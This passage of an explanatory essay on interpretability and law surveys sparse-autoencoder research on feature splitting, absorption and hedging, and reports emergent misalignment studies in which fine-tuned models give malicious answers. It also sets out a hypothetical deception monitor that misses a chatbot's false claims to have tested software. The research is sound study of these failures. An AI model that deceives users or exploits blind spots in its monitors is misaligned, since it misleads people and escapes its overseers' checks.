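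Models match human categories less well in finer comparisons. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, also from 2025, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues compared models with people, using data from classic psychology experiments on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models' representations grouped the items into human categories well above chance, but they matched human ratings of typicality poorly. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Typicality matters for law because it is often debatable whether an atypical case belongs to a category. The researchers also measured how well each set of categories balances compression against lost detail, and found that the models compressed more efficiently than people did. They suggested that human concepts keep extra detail because people need it to adapt to new situations.

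### Does the argument reach categories drawn for a purpose?

None of this evidence concerns categories like California's "fish", which legislators defined for a purpose. The argument can still extend to them, because statutes and judgments are also part of the world that a language model learns to predict. A model that predicts court decisions well has to track what courts count as a vehicle. But how strongly training pushes a model to learn a category depends on how much the training data reveals about it. Captioned photographs, for example, give an image generator almost no information about how courts apply copyright law.

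Even a model that predicts rulings perfectly may have no single feature for the legal category. In the chicken coop case, it could represent the iron wheels, the tractor and the rule's aim of protecting roads separately, and combine them only when prompted about the law. The model would then capture the pattern in the rulings without a direction that a developer could find and remove, which leaves a gap in the third step of the argument.

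### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, examined this gap in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepts that models represent many features as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together, these claims imply that a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely.

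Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts that such a catalogue could list. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, but the counter need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output.

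The more important objection for lawyers and regulators concerns tacit representation, an idea that Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something tacitly if it behaves as if it represented it, but no internal part stands for it. Many animals behave as if they aimed to maximise the number of their descendants, but a collection of separate habits produces this effect. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched hundreds of possible continuations. It contains a record of the decision, but the reasons for the decision may not be represented anywhere in the program.

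Smith applies this to goals and deception. A model could deceive people systematically through many separate dispositions, without any direction that represents deception. A developer who searched every direction and removed the suspicious ones could not conclude that the model was honest. Smith does not claim that models work this way, and his argument is compatible with finding particular worrying representations, but it is a reason to doubt any guarantee that all of them have been found.

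### Proxies and missing concepts

A unit can also play the same causal role as a human concept in one set of tasks but not in some task outside that set. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, calls such a unit a functional concept proxy. A real concept, in Boge's modest sense, is stable, open to revision and combinable with other concepts. A dog shows this flexibility when it treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat.

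Boge argued that training a network to minimise a single loss is probably not enough to give it a concept. That argument is less convincing for current language models, which can apply an unfamiliar definition from a prompt to new cases. The definition of a proxy for a concept is still useful, because it describes a unit that passes every test on the researcher's examples but misclassifies cases that come before a court.

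Models may also use concepts that people lack. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. Boge worries about an "Actually Smart Hans", a network that succeeds because it uses a sound feature for which people have no concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued that people should coin new words for machine concepts. They taught models such words by training only the new word's embedding. One word controlled the length of responses and another controlled their variety. These trials show that a new word can give people control over a model, but they are weak evidence that the model has concepts people lack, because people already have concepts for length and variety.

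*Concept frustration* offers a way to detect when a list of human concepts is missing one that matters. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. A traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. For two known concepts $r$ and $l$ and a latent $j$, frustration occurs when

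$$\mathrm{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

Here $Z_{rl}$ is the similarity between the directions for the two known concepts, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ are their similarities to the latent. These work like cosine similarities, except that they give more weight to changes in the activation that affect the answer to the task. Suppose the known concepts have a similarity of −0.5 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the latent. Then the latent frustrates the pair, because the product $S_{rj}S_{lj}$ is 0.25, which is positive, while $Z_{rl}$ is negative. The size of the product measures how strongly the latent frustrates the pair.

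Parisini and colleagues tested the measure on 28,000 news headlines labelled for sarcasm, training classifiers that had to reach their answer through named concepts. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both go with strong sentiment. The measure showed more frustration between positive and negative sentiment when the researchers left strong sentiment off the list of concepts. A test with pictures of gulls and terns gave the same result. Both differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488), and the researchers had picked concepts they already knew would conflict. Ordinary cosine similarity did not detect the difference in either test. The results suggest that some mismatches come from an incomplete human list, and that adding the missing concept can reduce them.

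### Emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence that models form broad evaluative categories comes from a 2025 experiment on computer code. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for vulnerabilities, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

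Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI and worked on the study, describes its control experiments in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model on secure code. It also mostly disappeared when the answers were still insecure but the users had asked for vulnerable code, for example for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended not only on the insecure code but also on whether the assistant was secretly exposing an unsuspecting user to harm or helping a student. These cases differ in purpose, as do those of Fuller's two men in the railway station, and here the model's generalisation followed that difference. However, the prompts stated the purpose, so the model did not have to infer an extrinsic fact.

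OpenAI researchers then looked for the cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first showed that training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when they trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suggested that the training was drawing on a representation the model already had.

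The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations and compared the latents' activity before and after fine-tuning. They then picked the 1,000 most promising latents by this measure, tested each by steering, and kept the 10 that controlled misalignment best. The most effective one represented what they called a toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The latent was active in all the misaligned models they examined. It had a causal effect on a whole class of behaviour in contexts that the fine-tuning had not used.

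Other models give similar results. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered individual latents in four open-weight models and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these latents, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the case for a match, which predicts that models learn evaluative categories from human writing.

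### Why the broad category wins

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that surveyed experts failed to predict how widely fine-tuning on insecure code would affect a model's behavior. It also found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the subject of its training data, but that the general solution, misbehaving across subjects, is measurably more stable and efficient. Evans's intuitive explanation in the 80,000 Hours interview is that fine-tuning changes the character of the assistant that the model simulates. An assistant that is kind and honest about everything except Python would be a strange character, and the training text contains few like it, so a generally malicious character is a more probable fit to the same examples.

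Minegishi and colleagues gave a more geometric explanation in 2026. When training strengthens the direction for one behaviour, it also strengthens overlapping directions for harmful behaviours, in proportion to their similarity. The researchers found that features associated with the harmful training data were closer to toxic features than those associated with harmless data were. Removing the half of the training data closest to the toxic features cut misaligned outputs by about a third, from 87 to 57. Removing examples at random reduced them much less. Most of the misalignment remained, so closeness as they measured it is only part of the explanation.

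If a single persona controls the behaviour, the model has something like a category of malice that a developer could target with an edit. If the cause is overlap between features, the behaviour may be broad partly because the model packs separate features into a limited space, and the developer might need to edit each harmful feature separately.

### How unified the category is

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* supports the view that there is one category. It reports that a direction taken from one fine-tuned model can remove misalignment from models trained on different datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this transfer depends on the format of the training data. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and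 insecure code had one of −0.04. When they used the insecure-code direction to correct the medical model, its misalignment increased.

Li and colleagues also found that the effect fades as prompts get further from the average training prompt in the original model's activation space. Across 822 test prompts, the closer ones drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation is probably weaker for single prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers to particular prompts would be afterwards. A category whose influence fades in this way is less all-or-nothing than the persona account suggests.

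Surface details such as response length can also affect whether a model seems to recover from misalignment. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery in other experiments but attributes most of it to differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. A model may also have no single unit that can be switched off to stop misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens other latents, and that strengthening some of these can restore good behaviour. Many of these latents caused little misalignment when researchers suppressed them in the original model.

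The category is also broader than the training data and doesn't match any legal category. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens latents related to sarcasm along with those for deception and manipulation, although sarcasm is lawful and often harmless. Researchers have also caused emergent misalignment by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues found that the direction this training produced had a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the one produced by training on bad medical advice, though no legislature would group bad taste in music with dangerous medical advice. A developer who removed that direction to stop the dangerous advice might also change how the model expresses harmless opinions.

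## Feature splitting and feature absorption

OpenAI's researchers found the latent for a toxic persona using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. Had they chosen a different number, they might have found several narrower latents, or one that also responded to other things. The number of latents and the strength of the sparsity penalty help determine whether a category such as fraud shows up as one latent, as many, or as a latent that misses some cases of fraud.

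### How one latent becomes several

Base64 is a way of writing any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent that responded to base64 text. According to Leask and colleagues, three latents replaced it in a larger dictionary: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for stretches that encode ordinary ASCII characters. Larger dictionaries also had latents for particular kinds of mathematics in place of a latent for mathematical text in general.

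Splits like these suggested that a larger dictionary shows finer parts of a model's representations, and that a large enough one might show the smallest. Leask and colleagues call these smallest parts canonical units. A set of canonical units must be unique, with no equally good alternative, and complete, with no feature missing. Each unit must also be atomic, meaning that it does not divide into smaller ones. If SAEs could find canonical units, a court could order a developer to remove the ones that make up the model's concept of fraud, and the order's meaning would not depend on settings the developer's engineers chose.

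To test completeness, the researchers trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They then added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction error fell, a procedure they call stitching.

The effect of adding a latent depended on whether the smaller SAE already had a similar one. Adding what the researchers call a novel latent, whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, usually reduced the error. Adding a latent with a higher similarity, which they call a reconstruction latent, usually increased the error because the sum then included almost the same contribution twice. Reconstruction latents could instead replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

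Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Some of the extra latents in a larger SAE therefore subdivide what a smaller one already covered, while others cover things it missed. The line between the two groups depends partly on the chosen similarity threshold because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the similarities form a continuous range. The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.4 when they repeated the test on a newer model.

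### Composite latents and the meta-SAE

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that larger SAEs do more than split a smaller SAE's latents into finer ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement even though "blue" and "square" are the simpler features.

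The researchers tested whether latents in a real dictionary, trained on GPT-2, were composites by training a second SAE on its 49,152 decoder directions. This meta-SAE treated each direction as an activation and rebuilt it from about four of its 2,304 units, called meta-latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents that included "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby split into meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words beginning with R. A latent for the Android operating system included a meta-latent for Californian cities.

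The meta-latents explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. The researchers also gave a language model the descriptions of the meta-latents for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. These results are good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but weaker evidence about what their parts are, since nearly half of the variance remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the method reconstructs the dictionary's weights without testing the model's activations or intervening on them, so it does not show that the language model represents Einstein by combining these parts.

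The number of latents a legal category has therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary with 10,000 latents has one for fraud. A dictionary with a million might have separate latents for phishing e-mails, fake invoices and investment scams, along with composites such as investment scams written in French. An engineer who found and switched off the phishing latent would leave the latents for other kinds of fraud active.

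In a test relevant to such edits, Leask and colleagues ablated up to 50 latents chosen for one concept and checked whether a probe for that concept got worse while probes for other concepts kept working. Scores on this test tended to fall as the dictionaries grew, though not steadily. The accuracy of the best single latent as a detector also changed with dictionary size, but differently for each dataset. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task. This is sensible for research but creates a problem for regulators, because two companies could choose different sizes and truthfully report different numbers of latents for the same category in the same model.

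### Why a general latent falls silent

Splitting does little harm when a researcher can find all the pieces. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe an SAE with two latents for words beginning with L, one for the small letter and one for the capital. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

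A detector with 80% precision and 72% recall has an F1 of 0.76. For words beginning with L, a detector using both latents scored about 0.08 higher than one using only the better latent, so the split was easy to see.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. It arises when one feature, the child, occurs only together with a more general one, the parent. For example, every instance of the word "short" is also a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues first showed the effect in a toy case where they knew the true features. They gave four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents on sums of these directions. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly in its own latent.

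The researchers then let the second feature occur only when the first was present, and kept its overall frequency at 5%. The latent for the first feature now fired when that feature appeared alone, but not when both appeared. The decoder direction of the second feature's latent had become a blend of both features.

The sparsity penalty accounts for this. Call the parent's direction $w_1$ and the child's $w_2$, both of length 1. Chanin and colleagues considered a family of SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. Their encoder and decoder directions are

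$$e_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad e_2 = w_2, \quad d_1 = w_1, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

With $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature. As $\delta$ grows, the child's decoder direction takes over more of the parent's, and the parent's encoder responds less when the child is present. Multiplying out gives the strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ of the two latents:

| Input | Share of inputs | $z_1$ (parent's latent) | $z_2$ (child's latent) | Rebuilt activation |
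|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 0 | $w_1$ |
| Parent and child | 5% | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)w_1 + w_2 + \delta w_1 = w_1 + w_2$ |

The rebuilt activation is exactly right in every row, whatever the value of $\delta$. The reconstruction error is therefore always 0 and gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. The penalty does depend on $\delta$. If $p_{10}$ is the share of inputs with the parent alone and $p_{11}$ the share with both, the expected sum of the strengths is

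$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Here $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20. The expected sum is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25 with full absorption, so training that reduces the penalty will push $\delta$ towards 1. At $\delta = 1$, the parent's latent fires on 20% of inputs although the parent is present on 25%, so its recall is 80%, but its precision is still 100%.

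The parent's latent fails to fire exactly when the child is present because the SAE can reconstruct the activation without it only in those cases. When the parent appears alone, no other latent is active, so the activation can't be reconstructed without the parent's latent. When the child is present, its latent has to fire anyway. Since the parent is always present too, the child's decoder direction can include the parent's without ever adding it by mistake. The parent's latent is then redundant, and the sparsity penalty keeps it from firing.

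The gap widens with more children. If the parent had three children that each occurred on 5% of inputs and never together, full absorption would leave the parent's latent active on 10% of inputs, with a recall of 40%.

The blended direction $w_1 + w_2$ in this derivation has length $\sqrt{2}$, whereas all decoder directions in the basic SAE have length 1. If training fixes the blended direction's length at 1, the child's latent has to fire at a strength of about 1.41 instead of 1, and the expected sum with full absorption is about 0.27. That is still below 0.30, so the incentive for absorption remains.

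Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers one family of SAEs with features at right angles and equal strengths, and does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs features. The toy experiment partly addresses this limit, because ordinary training produced the absorbing solution by itself. Absorption also does not require superposition, since four features fit easily at right angles into 50 dimensions.

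Under less regular conditions, absorption is partial, and the parent's latent fires weakly. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent activated at 1.00 for a parent of strength 1 on its own, but at only 0.22 when the child was also present. If the parent's strength dropped to 0.75 in the child's presence, the latent did not fire. When they let the child occur without the parent 5% of the time, the latent activated at 0.67 when both were present. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would therefore detect the parent alongside the child only in the last of these conditions.

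Many newer SAEs have no penalty on the sum of strengths. TopK SAEs instead keep the few largest strengths on each input and set the others to 0. Batch TopK SAEs apply the same limit on average across many inputs. Absorption also appeared in a toy batch TopK SAE. Representing parent and child with one latent frees a place within the limit for another latent, which improves the reconstruction.

### The word "short"

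Chanin and colleagues ran a test on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using the large public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on it. The task was to name the first letter of a word. Spelling is of little legal interest, but people agree on which words start with S, while they don't always agree on what counts as fraud or deception.

In an SAE on an early layer, one latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe for S classified it correctly. A latent that responded to variants of the word, such as "SHORT", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S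 direction to the activation as the main latent would have.

An ablation test showed that the model relied on this contribution. The researchers measured how far the model's score for the correct letter exceeded its average score for the other letters. Setting the "short" latent to 0 reduced this margin by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5.

This result alone doesn't show which part of the latent mattered. A latent for "short" presumably carries information about the word's meaning, and removing that information might confuse the model in some other way. The researchers therefore repeated the ablation after projecting the probe's direction out of the latent, so that switching the latent off no longer removed any of the S direction. The effect disappeared, so the model had been getting the first letter of "short" from the part of the latent that lay along the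 S direction.

The same gap can make an edit fail. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the model name a different first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others.

### Measuring the absorption rate

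One word in one SAE proves little about how common absorption is. Chanin and colleagues therefore defined an absorption rate, which they computed for each letter as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter, and select the latent that best detects it. If adding a second latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, treat the letter as split and include that latent too, and so on.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the selected latents are silent.
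3. Estimate how much each active latent affects the model's answer for those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S, the selected latents don't activate on 150 of them, and 100 of those 150 pass the fourth step. The absorption rate is then 10%. The other 50 are also misses, but they don't count as absorption.

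According to Shi and colleagues, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in SAEs that had more latents or allowed fewer of them to fire at once. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models. In SAEs with few active latents, letter detectors tended to have high precision but low recall. Allowing more active latents tended to raise recall but lower precision, and none of the SAEs matched the linear probes.

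The exact rates are less reliable than the finding that absorption occurs. The researchers chose the three thresholds by inspecting the data, although they report that a range of values would have worked about as well. Shi and colleagues object that nobody has estimated how often the procedure counts a word as absorbed when it isn't. The measure also misses some absorption, because it excludes latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It stops working from about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the information about the letter to a later position in the text.

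The bigger limitation for legal purposes is that the absorption rate of 0.35 was measured on first letters, so it gives no estimate for fraud or sexual explicitness. The conditions that produce absorption do seem likely to hold for those categories, since phishing is always fraud and many legal categories contain narrower ones. But a word has only one spelling, whereas a piece of fraud may be recognizable as fraud in several ways at once, which could make absorption more or less common.

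### Hedging in small dictionaries

If a developer uses a small dictionary to try to avoid both splitting and absorption, the SAE may mix correlated features into one latent, which researchers call hedging. This can happen when the SAE has fewer latents than there are features, because mixing correlated features can reduce the reconstruction error.

The parent and child from the toy case show why. Suppose there is room for only one latent, which fires at strength 1 whenever the parent is present, and let its decoder direction be $w_1 + a w_2$. The choice of $a$ sets how much of the child gets mixed in. When the parent appears alone, the squared error is $a^2$, and when both appear it is $(1-a)^2$. The average error is

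$$0.20\,a^2 + 0.05\,(1-a)^2$$

A pure parent latent, with $a = 0$, has an average error of 0.05. The error is smallest at $a = 0.2$, where it is 0.04. Training therefore produces a direction that is slightly wrong for every input instead of one that matches the parent and leaves out the child. An engineer who used this latent to strengthen the parent feature would also add some of the child feature where it doesn't belong.

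The reconstruction term of the loss causes hedging, and the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Shi and colleagues report that hedging gets worse as dictionaries get narrower, while absorption gets worse as they get wider. Allowing more latents to fire doesn't necessarily help. According to a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues cite, SAEs learn mixtures of correlated features when too few latents can fire and useless mixtures when too many can, and many widely used SAEs are too sparse.

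### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Absorption comes from treating parent and child features as competitors, so several teams have tried to build the hierarchy into the SAE. The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) describe in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Its latents are in a fixed order. During training, the SAE rebuilds each activation several times, first from a small group of the earliest latents and then from larger and larger groups that include it. The early latents must therefore rebuild the activation reasonably well without the later ones, which encourages them to stay general.

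In the toy case, suppose the parent's latent is in the first group and the child's is not. On inputs with both features, the first group has to approximate $w_1 + w_2$. The squared error is 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, so the latent keeps firing when the sparsity pressure is too weak to outweigh this difference. But the first group is also a small dictionary, so one would expect some hedging in it.

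A different approach adds a penalty for pairs of latents that look redundant. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, call theirs cross-sample consistency regularization. For each latent, the method finds another with a similar decoder direction and calculates

$$\rho^2\left(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_j\|\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, or 0 if that is negative, and $\|Z_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared strengths over a batch of inputs. In a batch of 100 inputs from the toy case, suppose 20 contain the parent alone and 5 contain both features. Without absorption, the directions are at right angles, so $\rho$ and the new penalty are both 0. With full absorption, $\rho^2$ is 0.5, the two norms are about 4.5 and 3.2, and the new penalty is about 3.8. Absorption also lowers the ordinary penalty from 30 to about 27, so a large enough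 weight on the new term makes the total penalty higher with absorption than without it.

Jin and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents. Batch TopK served as the baseline, and the others were modified versions of it. One of these, OrtSAE, penalizes similar decoder directions without considering how strongly the latents fire. The figures are averages over five training runs:

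| SAE | Absorption rate | Average highest similarity to another latent | Preservation of the model's output (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds, and Matryoshka training cut it by about four fifths. Jin and colleagues rank their own method first among those that preserve the model's output, a group that excludes the Matryoshka SAE. But the Matryoshka SAE's score for preserving output was only 0.003 lower, and someone who needs a reliable detector might well accept that loss for an absorption rate about half as high. The gap between C²R and OrtSAE is small compared with the variation between runs.

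C²R's guarantee holds only under a condition on how strongly the parent and child features fire. The researchers found that 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked met this condition. They also warn that the method may suppress legitimate features whose directions are fairly similar. That could matter in law, where fraud and aggressive but lawful advertising may well have similar representations but must be kept distinct.

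Martin-Linares and Ling list other problems that Matryoshka SAEs leave unsolved: redundant and composite latents, differences between training runs, and the extra computation for repeated reconstructions. They tried to extract a stable core by training seven times in succession and keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. The core contained only 197 latents from a dictionary of about 65,000. Using it in new SAEs improved several benchmark scores, but it is far too small to cover the categories in a legal code.

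Neither design records which latent is the parent of which. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) give each lower-level latent a parent and let it fire only when the parent fires. They also require the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and during training they assign new parents to latents that never fire. On GPT-2 Small, the Tree SAE performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and both did better than an ordinary TopK SAE.

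The Tree SAE's main advantage was in finding parent and child latents that are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues show that the test used in earlier work, which checks whether the child fires only when the parent does, can pair unrelated latents. In one case, it paired a latent that responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", with a supposed child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the first latent also fired weakly on those political words for no apparent reason. The researchers therefore also required the decoder directions of both latents to align with a probe trained to detect the child's concept. The Tree SAE had more pairs that passed both tests than the other SAEs did.

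Even so, some pairs in the tree had no sensible connection, and many latents never fired. The rule that makes the tree also makes it risky to use as a detector, because if a parent wrongly fails to fire on some input, none of the latents below it fire either.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that SAE latents will fail to match some categories even with better training. In a ReLU SAE, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. The region where several latents all fire therefore has no holes or dents. If three inputs lie on a line in that space and the two outer ones activate every latent in the group, the middle one must too. The group therefore can't capture a category if an excluded case lies between included ones.

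This is a problem for rules with exceptions. A statute may forbid a kind of copying but exempt parody. If parodies lie among the forbidden copies in the model's space, no group of latents will fire together on all the forbidden copies without also firing together on parodies. A detector could combine latents in another way, such as by flagging copying unless a latent for parody is active, but this requires the dictionary to have that latent.

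### What a silent latent would mean for a deception monitor

Chanin and colleagues give deceptive behaviour as an example of a case where users need to know that a latent tracks everything it seems to track. Neither they nor the teams trying to fix absorption measured it in a latent for deception, so what follows is an inference from the toy case and the spelling experiments. It also assumes that the model has a general feature for deception.

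Suppose a company monitors a chatbot with a latent that fires when the chatbot deceives a user. Suppose the chatbot sometimes falsely claims to have tested software, often enough that the SAE has a separate latent for these claims. If that latent absorbs the direction for deception, the general latent won't fire on them. An engineer who looked at the general latent's strongest activations would see only real deception, not the cases it missed. The absorbing latent might have a harmless label such as "software testing", just as the latent that absorbed the direction for the letter S looked like a latent for the word "short".

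The monitor would miss false claims about tests, so the share of deception it catches would depend on how common those claims are. If they made up 20% of the deceptive replies in the company's evaluation, the monitor would catch 80% of the deception. If the company then offered the chatbot to programmers, and such claims made up 90% of its deceptive replies to them, the same monitor would catch 10%. Switching off the general latent to make the chatbot honest would also fail on these claims, because the latent is already at 0.

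A linear probe might do better, as the probe for S did with the word "short". But it would need training examples that cover many kinds of deception, and someone would have to think to include false claims about software tests.

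## Whether the fragments belong to the model or to the tool

An engineer who finds five latents for fraud in a dictionary might draw a conclusion about the model itself:

1. An SAE breaks activations down into the features that the model uses.
2. This SAE has several latents for fraud, and none of them covers all of it.
3. The model therefore has no unified representation of fraud.

If this argument is right, a court that orders a developer to remove the model's concept of fraud is asking for something that doesn't exist. But its first premise is doubtful, because the number of latents for a category changes with dictionary size even when the model stays the same. At least some of the splitting must therefore come from the SAE.

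### Two clusters and a thousand latents

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested what SAEs do with data that has only two features. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers. To make one, the researchers chose a fixed point $\mu$ or its opposite $-\mu$ with equal probability, then added random noise in every dimension. An SAE with two latents found the two clusters. The researchers also built an SAE with 1,000 latents, drawing the latents' directions at random from a scaled version of the data. This SAE had a lower loss than the best SAE with two latents, whatever the weight of the sparsity penalty. SAEs trained in the ordinary way on this data also used many latents.

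This seems to happen because the loss treats an error in reconstructing noise just like an error in reconstructing a meaningful feature. The point $\mu$ has a squared length of 4, and the noise adds 1 in each of the 100 dimensions, so a data point has an average squared length of 104. Only 5 of the 104 lies along the line through the two clusters. Two latents on that line therefore leave an error of at least 99, all of it noise, and only more latents can reduce it.

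*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an infinitely wide SAE with one latent per input can reconstruct everything perfectly and still reveal no structure. Jin and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that the sparsity pressure that causes absorption also favours splitting, whether that pressure comes from a penalty or a TopK limit.

Makelov and colleagues found similar splitting in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". To do so, it tracks whether the correct name came first or second. The researchers built a supervised dictionary by averaging the activations for each of these two values. Swapping one average for the other had the intended effect on the model's prediction more than 80% of the time. Yet in one part of the model, SAEs trained on the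 same kind of sentence split this two-way distinction into 10 or more latents, each of which fired on a small group of sentences with no clear common meaning. The engineer's inference would have been wrong here, since a single swap was enough to change the property.

SAEs trained from different random starting points, or on different sentences, produced pieces that resembled one another more than chance would predict, so the split wasn't purely accidental. The researchers acknowledged that the two-way distinction might not belong to the sparsest description of the model's activations. Even so, a developer who wants to edit the model needs something that controls its behaviour, which the sparsest description may not provide.

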